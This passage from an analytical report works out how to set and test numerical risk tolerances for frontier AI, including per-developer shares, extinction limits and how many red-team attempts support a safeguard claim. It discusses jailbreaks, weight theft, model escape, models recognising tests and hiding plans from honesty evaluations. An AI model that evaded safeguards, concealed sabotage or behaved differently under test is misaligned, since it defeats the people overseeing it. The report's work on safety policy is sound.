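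The comparison with industrial levels is limited because AI safeguards fail more like software than like valves. A prompt that gets past a filter will often do so again for anyone who copies it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a test predicts reliability only if its inputs resemble those in real use. Attackers look for inputs that testers missed, so a developer could run a filter on a million ordinary requests without a failure and still know little about how well it would stop a determined expert.

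Developers could still use the four-step calculation along with a cap on claims like the British nuclear one. Suppose a company estimates the inherent risk at a rung as 1 in 100 a year and will tolerate 1 in 100,000, so it needs a 1,000-fold reduction. If its evidence supports only a 100-fold reduction from filters and monitoring, it can't assume the remaining tenfold. It has to get that from another measure, such as limiting who may use the model, or withhold the model.

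## Choosing a tolerance for AI risk

The four-step calculation starts from a tolerable frequency, which no engineering method supplies. Someone has to decide which harm to limit, whose risk to measure, whether to count total or added risk, how many models the limit covers, over what period it applies, and who may set it. Each decision can change the answer by a factor of ten or more, so these decisions have to be made before arguing about the number.

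### Which harm to limit

Legislators have already set some thresholds for the size of harm. California's SB 53 concerns foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments moved the law closer to California's, so the figure may differ in the text that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law sets a numerical limit on the probability of such an incident.

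Researchers have begun to adopt these harm thresholds. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview from October 2026, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says his group's study of AI-enabled terrorism uses 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, because some frontier AI laws do. Other definitions start higher. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The epidemic forecasts described earlier count only outbreaks that kill more than 100,000 people.

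A low death-toll cut-off covers attacks that are serious and, at least in other industries, common enough to leave some data. A high one concentrates effort on disasters that a country could not easily recover from. But a limit that applies only above 100,000 deaths sets no limit on smaller disasters, and a single limit for everything above 50 deaths sets the same tolerance for a bombing and a pandemic.

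It is therefore better to set several limits. A tolerance might allow an incident with more than 50 deaths once in 1,000 years, and one with more than 100,000 deaths once in a million years. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Setting separate risk thresholds for different types of harm scored 1.22, one of the higher results.

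Some harms can't be fully measured in deaths or dollars. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, cover severe harm to human rights, inequality, and unwelcome changes in a society's values. They argue that a narrow focus on weapons and other advanced capabilities draws attention away from harm that AI already does. That is a good reason to have rules on harms such as discrimination, but those rules would need their own measures, because a yearly frequency suits sudden disasters better than slow damage.

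### One person's risk or the chance of a disaster

In the forecasts described earlier, AI added about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, even with protections in place. That is about one extra epidemic every 1,000 years, or at least 100 expected deaths a year. Whether this is acceptable depends on which of two common measures a regulator uses.

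Spread over 8.2 billion people, 100 deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 82 million for each person. The US nuclear objective for prompt death is about 40 times higher. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable and 1 in 10,000 as the most that members of the public should bear for society's benefit. Britain's nuclear principles use the same two figures. By any of these standards, this added risk from AI is tiny.

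In the same document, HSE also proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at once is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The extra epidemic is five times as frequent as this limit allows and kills at least 2,000 times as many people.

To compare disasters of different sizes, regulators plot the frequency of events that kill at least *N* people against *N*. The simplest way to extend a limit to larger disasters is to keep frequency times deaths constant. A limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for events that kill at least 50 people then becomes 1 in 10 million a year for events that kill at least 100,000, and the epidemic forecast is 10,000 times higher than that. People who think one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths would prefer a steeper line, which would make the gap bigger.

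| Limit | What it covers | Highest yearly chance allowed | Epidemic forecast | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear objective | Prompt death of one person near a reactor | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 82 million | About 40 times below |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | Death of one person | 1 in a million | 1 in 82 million | 82 times below |
| British limit for the public | Death of one person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 82 million | 8,200 times below |
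| British limit for a major accident | 50 or more deaths at once | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 times above |
| The same limit, extended | 100,000 or more deaths at once | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 times above |

The verdicts differ because individual risk divides the death toll by the number of people exposed. Regulators designed the individual limits for the neighbours of a plant. If 10,000 neighbours each face a risk of 1 in a million per year, one of them dies every century on average. If everyone on Earth faces the same risk, 8,200 people die every year on average. Few people would call the equivalent, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people every 12 years, broadly acceptable.

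Societal risk is therefore the better measure for a catastrophe. Much of the harm comes from so many people dying at once, when hospitals fill up and governments struggle to respond, and an average over the world's population doesn't reflect that. Individual risk is still useful for checking fairness, such as whether most of the danger falls on people in regions without vaccines.

The British disaster limit has weaknesses as a benchmark. It comes from a judgment about a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers considered the risk, after improvements, just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crowd crush. It also applies to each site separately, so if 1,000 sites each just met it, Britain would expect an accident with at least 50 deaths every five years.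 HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk, so for British companies the limit has been closer to advice than law.

The AI estimate is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 0 to 0.2 percentage points, and it covers every developer. If five developers shared the 0.1 points equally, each would be exactly at the 1 in 5,000 limit, but for disasters at least 2,000 times deadlier than the ones that limit was written for. Even if the extended line were 100 times too strict, the industry's total would still be 100 times higher than a corrected line would allow, so only an added risk very close to zero would pass.

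### Total risk or added risk

A tolerance can limit the total risk people face, whatever its source, or only the added risk, which is the part a developer can control. Koessler and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to do a given amount of damage "must not increase by more than Y percentage points".

The main difficulty with added risk is choosing the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, says a baseline fixed at a past date is consistent but could hold back a company whose rivals are less careful, and would be hard to sustain without industry-wide or international standards. A baseline that moves with the market avoids this, but allows what the forum calls "risk creep".

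European transport regulators use a rule that seems to avoid both problems. Ziosi and colleagues describe it by its French acronym, GAMAB (roughly "globally at least as good"), and it allows a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This works for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk does not rise. But older AI models often stay in use after a new one is released, and nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Even if each new model were only as risky as the last, the total risk could rise with every release. To apply the rule properly, a developer would have to withdraw the old model or count the risk from both.

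A workable compromise is to measure added risk against a world without advanced AI and cap the total across all models released so far. The epidemic forecasts have this form, with a baseline of 0.3% a year. Researchers could re-estimate the baseline every few years, because laboratory equipment gets cheaper whether or not AI improves. Under this approach, a competitor's careless release would use up part of the cap instead of raising it.

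### One model or the whole industry

The public faces the total risk from every developer, but a regulator can only hold each company to its own part. A limit for the industry therefore needs dividing. Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a disaster with more than 100,000 deaths. It could divide the limit in four steps:

1. Reserve a fifth for sources that no listed developer controls, such as openly available models and new companies. This leaves 8 in 100,000.
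2. Divide the rest by domain, with half for biological weapons and a quarter each for cyberattacks and loss of control. The domains get 4, 2 and 2 in 100,000.
3. Divide each domain equally among five developers. Each gets 1 in 125,000 for biological weapons and 1 in 250,000 for each of the others.
4. Require each developer to fit everything it does into its shares, including all its models on sale, theft of its weights, and its testing.

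Each developer's shares add up to 1 in 62,500. This total depends heavily on the size of the reserve. If the reserve had to be 60% of the limit, every developer's share would halve. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects most of the danger of a major incident to come from poorly protected closed models and from open models, which he puts about six months behind the best closed systems.

Dividing the allowed risk equally among developers is simple, but it gives a company with a weak model as large a share as the one at the frontier. Shares in proportion to capability would better match the risk each company poses, but would reward companies for building more dangerous models. Developers could also trade allowances, as power companies do with some pollution permits. But the richest company could buy the right to take most of the risk, and the people exposed to that risk would get none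 of the money.

Simply adding up developers' risks probably overstates the total for misuse, as explained earlier, so these shares are cautious for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

No government has divided a total risk limit among AI companies, but a developer can still choose its own share. It would decide what total risk it thinks tolerable, count the companies with comparable models, take a fraction of that total, and publish the count. If companies don't divide the limit, five of them might each use up all of it.

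Nobody could check a share of 1 in 125,000 precisely, since the estimates of half the forecasters in the epidemic surveys spanned a factor of 200. The division is more useful for planning, because a developer can use it to tell whether its safeguards need to be twice or a hundred times as strong.

### Over what period

A yearly limit is easy to compare with limits in other industries, but a developer could stay within it while taking most of the risk in a short time. A company that takes on risk at ten times the average permitted rate for one month, and none for the rest of the year, uses only 83% of its allowance. So the limit also needs a ceiling on the rate at any moment. HSE applies a similar principle to machinery. If good practice requires a guard, the machine must have one, however briefly anyone uses it. Likewise, a company couldn't justify removing a model's safeguards for a week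 of testing by averaging the risk over the year.

For hidden misalignment, a limit per model makes more sense than a limit per year, because the developer takes the risk again with each model it builds. A developer that accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and releases four models that year can accept a risk of 1 in 40,000 for each.

The acceptable yearly risk also depends on how long people expect the danger to last. Someone who would accept a total risk of 1% could allow 0.1% a year if the dangerous period lasts ten years, but only about 0.01% a year if it lasts a century.

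### Who has the standing to decide

A company that releases a model gets much of the benefit, while people who never use it share the risk. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* addresses the same conflict in its own industry. It says that in Britain, elected representatives in Parliament settle the public's attitude to major hazards, advised by experts and consulting those who may benefit or be harmed.

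Most experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey also opposed leaving the decision to one party. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. The same statement about governments scored −0.42, and one about panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08. The concern that conflicts of interest could influence the process scored 1.54, the second-highest result. These results are suggestive at best, because the survey dates from autumn 2024, fewer than half of those invited took part, and nearly two-thirds of respondents who gave a location were in the United States, Britain or France.

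Companies have an argument for setting the number themselves, because they know most about their models and have to decide about releases whether or not anyone else has set a limit. That knowledge helps them estimate the risk, but it doesn't help them judge whether strangers should bear it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the final judgement about risks and benefits requires "inclusive public discourse". Until that discourse happens, a company can set a provisional limit, explain who chose it and why, and agree to replace it when a public body sets one.

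Governments have more authority, but an epidemic would cross borders. California's legislature answers to about 40 million people, while a model released there could endanger everyone. An agreement between countries would have the best claim to set the total acceptable risk, and national regulators could then enforce the shares.

### Four ways to arrive at a number

The experts in the survey gave only mild support to most methods for setting a risk threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61, and weighing costs against benefits 0.59. Using the risks people accept in everyday life scored −0.02.

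**Comparison with accepted hazards.** Like the British disaster limit, the US nuclear rule offers a comparison. It limits a plant's added risk to 0.1% of the ordinary risk. The forecasters put the yearly chance of a deliberate or accidental epidemic without advanced AI at 0.3%, so the same rule would let AI add 3 in a million a year, or about 1 in 330,000. The comparisons in this section give limits from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10 million, a 2,000-fold range, but all are below the forecast of 1 in 1,000.

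The weakness is that someone has to pick the hazard, and a company could pick one that permits more risk. The 0.3% is also only an estimate of how dangerous the world already is, not a risk that anyone has really accepted. A rule based on it would allow more risk from AI as the world became more dangerous.

**ALARP.** Regulators could apply the British test for nuclear plants to the epidemic forecast. Righetti's valuation, described earlier, is about $8 million per death. A measure that halved the epidemic risk would save 50 expected deaths a year, worth about $400 million. If a grossly disproportionate cost again means more than three times the benefit, the industry would have to pay up to $1.2 billion a year for the measure. With Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that limit would rise to $30 billion a year.

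The judgement should also depend on the size of the disaster. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that what counts as grossly disproportionate should take account of large numbers of people dying "in one go".

ALARP alone does not limit how much risk can remain. If no effective safeguard exists, a company can do everything practicable and still leave a 1% yearly chance of disaster. The British system therefore needs an upper limit, beyond which HSE rules out all but exceptional activities, whatever their benefits. The experts in the survey supported the same structure for AI, with an upper limit (1.25), a lower level below which no more safeguards are necessary (0.91), and ALARP between them (0.90).

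**Weighing costs against benefits** requires a company to say what a release is for, and lets it compare releasing a model now with releasing it later. But on its own it sets no upper limit on risk, since a large enough benefit can justify any level of it. Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to uncertain, safety-critical decisions where people can't put a monetary value on much of the harm.

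Robust decision making, an alternative from climate planning, tests each option against many plausible futures. Suppose a company can release a model to everyone or only to vetted customers. If the added risk is 0.001 points a year, the open release may be slightly better. If it is 1 point, the open release is far worse. The restricted release does tolerably well in both cases, so a company that can't tell which case it is in should choose it.

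**Asking or observing the public.** Researchers can look at the risks people take when they drive or fly, but those risks differ from exposure to an epidemic that a stranger started with an AI model. Drivers choose to drive, benefit from the trip and can slow down, while nobody chooses to be exposed to such an epidemic.

Averages can also leave out what people object to. In the late 1990s, HSE estimated the British public's yearly risk of death from gas at about 1 in 1.5 million, below the level it considered broadly acceptable. The public remained concerned, partly because some landlords endangered tenants by skipping cheap safety checks, and the regulator responded with enforcement and publicity. People might well react the same way to an AI company that saved money on safeguards, even if the average risk was small.

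Asking people directly what risk they would accept avoids guessing from their behaviour, but few people have a settled view on whether the limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for a disaster they have never considered. A panel that spends several days with the evidence would probably give more stable answers, though those answers would depend on who chose the comparisons it saw.

None of these methods is good enough alone, but they can be combined. A public body could use comparisons to propose an upper limit, ask a citizens' panel whether that limit is tolerable, and require companies to reduce risks below it to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company could then use cost-benefit analysis to choose among the options that meet the limit.

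### What current rules and proposals ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a tolerance. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign the code must describe and justify how they decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They normally do this with risk tiers that are "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Estimates of risk are optional. Companies must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, weak tests, and safeguards that fail. Under Measure 4.2, they may go ahead with a model only if they find the risks acceptable.

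Another measure requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them express the result as a word such as "moderate". Under this wording, a company can comply without giving a probability for either the risk or the limit.

OpenAI's governance framework, which also serves as its response to the code, takes that approach. It describes three tiers of ability each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. At the top cyber tier, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory". For harmful manipulation, OpenAI expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

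In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared Measure 4.1 with the frameworks of eight companies, some of which were not signatories. Only xAI used numerical thresholds throughout. Besides its limit on answers to restricted questions, it required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The institute noted that xAI hadn't tied these numbers to any threat scenario or specific safeguard. Three Chinese companies had no public framework.

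The Berkeley recommendations are more helpful on method. Raman and colleagues advise developers to leave wide margins for uncertainty, to compare "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk with a suitable baseline, to match the likelihood of each outcome with its severity, and to set thresholds together with outside groups. They would rather developers set "good, not perfect" thresholds now than better ones after a disaster. But they deliberately avoid standard severity scales and definitive likelihoods, so a developer that follows their advice still has to choose its own numerical tolerance.

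### Extinction

The methods above give very different limits for a disaster that kills everyone. Each person's risk then equals the chance of the event, so the British individual limit would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year. Extending the British disaster limit to 8.2 billion deaths gives about 1 in 800 billion a year. The first limit is about 80 million times the second, though both are derived from the same document.

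Expected deaths alone aren't enough to choose a tolerance. It is hard to treat a 1 in 82 million yearly chance of extinction as equal to the epidemic forecast, though both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. An average toll is a sensible guide when society can survive the bad years and learn from them, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

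The toll also depends on whether future people count. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because extinction also ends all future lives. If 800 billion people would otherwise be born, counting them makes the toll about 100 times larger and the tolerable chance 100 times smaller. With a long enough future, even a guessed one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction could outweigh every other consideration. Testing a model can't show how many future people to count.

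People who give full weight to future generations therefore tend to want a limit far below those for other disasters, and some would accept almost no risk. People who count mainly those alive today can reach the opposite conclusion. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. If the delay halved a 0.1% chance of extinction, it would save about 4 million lives on average, too few to justify it, but halving a 1% chance would save about 41 million, easily enough.

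The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others who think extinction is likely want governments to halt the development of more advanced systems, and for them the exact tolerance hardly matters. Sceptics reply that any probability of extinction is a guess, and that people could use a limit based on one to justify whatever they already wanted. HSE believes society regards certain risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this view would forbid anything with the slightest chance of ending humanity, so even its supporters need a level below which they ignore the risk.

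One way to set a limit without counting future people is to compare AI risk with the natural risk of extinction. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If the natural risk were 1 in 100,000 a year, we would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long, so the true figure is probably lower. A limit of 1 in a million a year would keep AI's contribution to at most a tenth of the 1 in 100,000 ceiling. Only a species that survived could make this calculation, which weakens the evidence, and the comparison doesn't show that the natural risk is acceptable.

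A framework should state its extinction limit separately, along with the assumption about future people behind it, so that readers who reject the assumption can adjust the limit. If five developers equally shared the industry's limit of 1 in a million a year, each would have a limit of 1 in 5 million. A developer that released four models in a year would then have a limit of 1 in 20 million for each model.

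## Turning a tolerance into tests for each rung

Once someone has chosen a tolerance, the company has to convert it into results its staff can measure before a release. Epidemics are too rare for anyone to observe whether a model adds less than 1 in 5,000 to the yearly chance of one. Campos and colleagues use two kinds of measurement instead. A key risk indicator is a proxy for how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as how often attempts to trick the model fail.

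The thresholds for these indicators come in pairs. If a model reaches a given capability, its safeguards must reach a given strength, and if they can't, the company must stop development until they do. In the paper's invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench needs weight security at level 3 of RAND's five levels to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. According to a footnote, such links are still hard to establish with current methods.

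The example covers only one route to the harm. Better security stops a thief, but not a criminal who pays for the model and uses it, so a rung needs a control threshold for each route. Campos and colleagues list three types:

- containment, which covers theft of the weights and escape by the model
- deployment, measured for instance by the number of successful jailbreaks a month (a jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards)
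- assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that a model capable of great harm won't cause it

They add that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

A risk indicator differs from an ordinary benchmark because experts choose it for its link to harm. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel which hacking task a model would have to complete for a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company to rise by 10 percentage points. A company can do most of this work before the final training run, when it is under less commercial pressure to lower the requirement.

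### How strong the safeguards must be

In the expert survey's influenza scenario, for example, half of non-experts could make the virus, and without protections AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Suppose only one company's model is this capable, so the whole increase comes from that model.

A tolerance of 1 in 5,000 a year is 0.02 percentage points, so the safeguards have to cut the added risk about 48-fold. A tolerance of 1 in 100,000 a year is 0.001 percentage points and requires a 950-fold cut. The panel expected protections to cut the risk roughly tenfold, which would leave it at about five times the looser tolerance and about 100 times the stricter one.

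Righetti's inputs give a somewhat higher added risk of 1.2 points, for epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. Meeting the two tolerances would then require 60-fold and 1,200-fold cuts.

A company also needs to know what to require of less capable models. By the rule of thumb from Parry and colleagues' survey, each 10-point rise in novices' success at laboratory tasks adds about 0.2 points to the yearly risk.

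| Rise in novices' success with the model | Risk added without safeguards, per year | Cut needed for 1 in 5,000 | Cut needed for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.1 points | 5-fold | 100-fold |
| 10 points | 0.2 points | 10-fold | 200-fold |
| 20 points | 0.4 points | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 45 points | 0.9 points | 45-fold | 900-fold |

A rung that covers rises of 10 to 20 points needs the safeguards in the 20-point row, because the company may release a model just below the 20-point threshold.

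The table can also be read in reverse. If a company can show only a tenfold cut and its tolerance is 1 in 5,000, it may release a model that raises novices' success by up to 10 points. If its tolerance is 1 in 100,000, the limit is half a point, which is too small for any practical trial to detect.

Even a 10-point rise is hard to measure. Active Site's trial had about 77 people in each group. If a trial of that size found that the model raised success from 5% to 15%, the true rise could be from about 1 to 19 points. Campos and colleagues want evaluations to give an upper bound on capability, so a cautious company would treat that model as close to the 20-point threshold.

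These cuts apply to all routes combined. If the yearly chance of weight theft were 5%, as assumed earlier, theft alone would add almost 0.05 points in the influenza scenario. That would be more than twice the looser tolerance, even if the filters never failed.

### What a test can show

The simplest way to test a safeguard is to pay people to attack it and count how often they succeed. If n independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a 48-fold cut in risk therefore takes about 140 attempts without a success, and a 950-fold cut takes about 2,850. With Righetti's figure, the numbers are 180 and 3,600. These calculations assume that risk falls in proportion to the share of attempts that fail.

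The amount of work depends on what counts as an attempt. Clymer and colleagues set a minimum of two weeks per attempt. At that length, 140 attempts take more than five years of one person's work, and 2,850 take about 110 years. A large company could run the 140-attempt test for a major release, but it would probably struggle to complete the 2,850-attempt test for each new model.

Safeguards that only just meet the limit, letting through 1 attempt in 48, would block all 140 attempts and pass this test only about 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, they would have to let through no more than about 1 in 1,300. The company can make the test easier to pass by allowing one success in 225 attempts, or two in 300, but it has to choose the rule before testing starts. Otherwise it could keep adding attempts until the result looked good enough.

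### Attackers who learn from one another

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts to get past AI safeguards often aren't. Suppose ten testers make 14 attempts each, and each tester reuses the same few tricks. Their 140 attempts may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones, which would rule out only success rates above about 26%.

Real attackers cause a bigger problem because they choose what to try and share what works. Even if all 140 attempts fail, someone might post a method the next day that works for everybody, and the success rate could jump from less than 1 in 48 to nearly 100%.

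The time it takes to close a breach matters as much as the success rate. If a published method defeats the safeguards completely, and risk builds up evenly over the year, a 48-fold cut in risk allows less than eight days of failure a year, and a 950-fold cut allows about nine hours. These allowances are too strict when an attack takes months of continuous help, as in Clymer and colleagues' simulation, and too loose when an attacker can collect everything they need in one evening.

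Companies can measure response time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring raising a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm, so a concern should lead to a pause within about an hour. OpenAI set these targets for its own training and testing, but a team that met them for misuse could handle nine complete failures a year within the nine-hour allowance.

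The hour starts only when monitoring raises a concern. In the Hugging Face case, staff saw the first signs weeks before the breach. A company can test detection by staging attacks without telling its monitoring team, then recording how many the team finds and how long it takes.

Developers also keep attacking their own systems after the first round of tests. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. It also uses several layers of protection, relying mostly on isolation and monitoring during training and more on the model's own behaviour after release.

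Because one kind of request can defeat several filters at once, a company should test all its layers together instead of testing each one and multiplying the results.

Outside testers can add variety, but they often have little influence. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* finds that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, and found that the companies listened but disputed how serious its findings were and set the timetable for fixes themselves. A rung that depends on outside testing should include a deadline for acting on what the testers find.

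### xAI's two limits

xAI has come closest to publishing numerical pass marks. xAI (2025) set its limits on restricted answers (fewer than 1 in 20) and on dishonesty (less than half the time) in August, and xAI (2025) repeated them in December as its "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a model. The restricted questions, on biology and chemistry, come from a set that xAI developed with SecureBio. MASK, the honesty test, compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

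Safeguards with the same answer rate can leave very different risks. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 300 restricted questions and the model answers 5% of requests. If it refuses at random, each answer takes about 20 tries, so the attacker needs about 6,000 requests, which a simple program could send. If it always refuses the same 95% of the questions, the attacker gets only 15 answers, however often they ask. The first safeguard mostly slows the attacker down, while the second may stop the attack.

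Even if a 1 in 20 answer rate did cut risk 20-fold, the remaining risk might still be too high, depending on the model. In the influenza scenario, the remaining risk would be 0.0475 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,100 a year, more than twice the looser tolerance. For a model that adds 0.1 points without safeguards, it would be 1 in 20,000. To link the answer rate to a risk, xAI would need to estimate the inherent risk at each capability level, the number of people likely to try, and how far refusals reduce their chance of success.

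Test results also depend on which attacks are used. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) describes testing a broader set of harmful requests with thousands of queries in several languages, both with and without jailbreaks added, and having another model grade the answers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. But those attacks come from an internal collection of single-message jailbreak templates, and an attacker can hold a long conversation or try something the collection doesn't contain.

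The dishonesty limit is even harder to connect to a disaster. ailabwatch argues in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model could lie 49% of the time under pressure and still pass. It could also be honest on MASK but hide a plan in a situation the test doesn't cover. Linking the limit to the risk of disaster would require evidence that models with lower dishonesty rates are less likely to conceal sabotage, and by how much.

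xAI also treated the limit flexibly. When it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, it said the model's MASK results raised no serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the framework contained no exception for coding models.

xAI (2026) dropped both numbers in the version that took effect on 30 June. xAI now says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm and goes ahead only if the risk is "acceptable", with a safety margin. It is now looking at the right quantity, but outsiders have lost the only figures they could check.

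### A scale for rating jailbreaks

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws. Each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain is 0 if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools and 3 if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards.
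- Scope is 0 if the method works for one specific task and 3 if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack.
- Ease of deployment is 0 if an expert has to guide the model and 3 if a novice can automate an attack with little effort.
- Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the method takes great expense or special access and 3 if anyone can look it up.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the score for capability gain limits how much the other three can change it. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. Anthropic proposed a similar scale in July.

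A shared scale for rating breaches would help companies agree on which to fix first. It doesn't measure risk, because it leaves out how many people would exploit a breach, how long it would stay open, and how much damage they would do. The scores are also ranks, so a 3 isn't necessarily three times as bad as a 1.

The baseline also moves. If rivals release models that give the same help freely, a jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain today could score 0 in 2028, even if attacks have become more common. This scoring makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first, but a company with a cap on total risk would also need to count the harm from a jailbreak rated 0.

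A company could link a rating to risk by attaching numbers to each score. The draft covers only cyberattacks, but the influenza scenario can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a jailbreak gives attackers a third of the unguarded model's help, half of attackers find it, and it stays open for 30 days. It would let through about 1.4% of the risk without safeguards, or 0.013 percentage points, which is almost two-thirds of a tolerance of 1 in 5,000. Closing it in ten days would reduce that to about a fifth of the tolerance.

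### A rung written as a test

A company could use these pieces to write a rung that an outsider can check. The example below uses the looser tolerance, although the comparisons in the last section suggest it is too lax for a disaster this size. The example also assumes that the company's model is the only one available at this level.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | An epidemic that someone starts with the model's help and that kills more than 100,000 people |
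| Tolerance | The model adds at most 1 in 5,000 (0.02 points) to the yearly chance |
| Capability range | Novices succeed at laboratory tasks 10 to 20 points more often with the model than without it |
| Risk without safeguards | 0.4 points a year at the top of the range |
| Uncertainty margin | Three times, so the company plans for 1.2 points |
| Required control strength | A 60-fold cut overall; use, temporary breaches and theft may each leave 1 in 180 of the risk |
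| Evidence | About 540 two-week attacks on the full set of safeguards, none successful; a log of every general jailbreak and when staff closed it; an outside estimate of the chance of theft |
| Owner | A named executive |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or before the release of a more capable model |
| Action on breach | Limit biology help to vetted customers within a day; restore wider access only after new tests |

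The margin of three reflects the disagreement among forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey, where a quarter of the forecasts were at least three times the median. It covers only uncertainty in the forecast, because the number of attacks already allows for luck in testing.

Splitting the allowance equally among three routes raises the number of clean attempts each route needs from about 180 to about 540. Those 540 attempts would take about 21 years of work, or half a year for 42 full-time testers. The allowance for temporary breaches comes to two days of complete failure a year.

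The company could reduce the testing it needs by limiting access. If vetting customers cut the number of would-be attackers tenfold, and the company had evidence of this, about 53 clean attempts would be enough.

The allowance for theft is the weakest entry because it requires a yearly chance of theft below about 1 in 180, which no company can establish by trying to steal its own weights a few hundred times. Security audits and staged break-ins can support a judgement, but the figure is still an estimate. A theft also can't be undone. A company that can't defend the figure has to give theft a larger share of the allowance or build a less capable model.

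The entries resemble the risk register that Campos and colleagues recommend, which records each risk's owner, indicators, level before and after safeguards, and action plan. Writing the harm, tolerance and margin together lets a reviewer redo the calculation and see which entry is in dispute.

OpenAI's November proposal for industry-wide limits has the same if-then structure. Its risk indicator is perplexity and other tests, and its first control is a model's monitorability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open both the exact threshold and how a developer would pass the check. It also has no tolerance from which to derive either one.

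### OpenAI's guidelines for training safety cases

A safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and the word "acceptably" assumes a tolerance. OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases in training cover in detail the argument and who should approve it, but give much less detail on what level of risk is acceptable.

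Their scope is narrower than a rung's. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. They deal with misaligned behaviour, where clean trials are weaker evidence than they are for misuse, partly because a model may recognise a test. OpenAI's answer is to track how often models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further work. The recognition rate is a useful control indicator because it affects how far anyone can trust the other tests.

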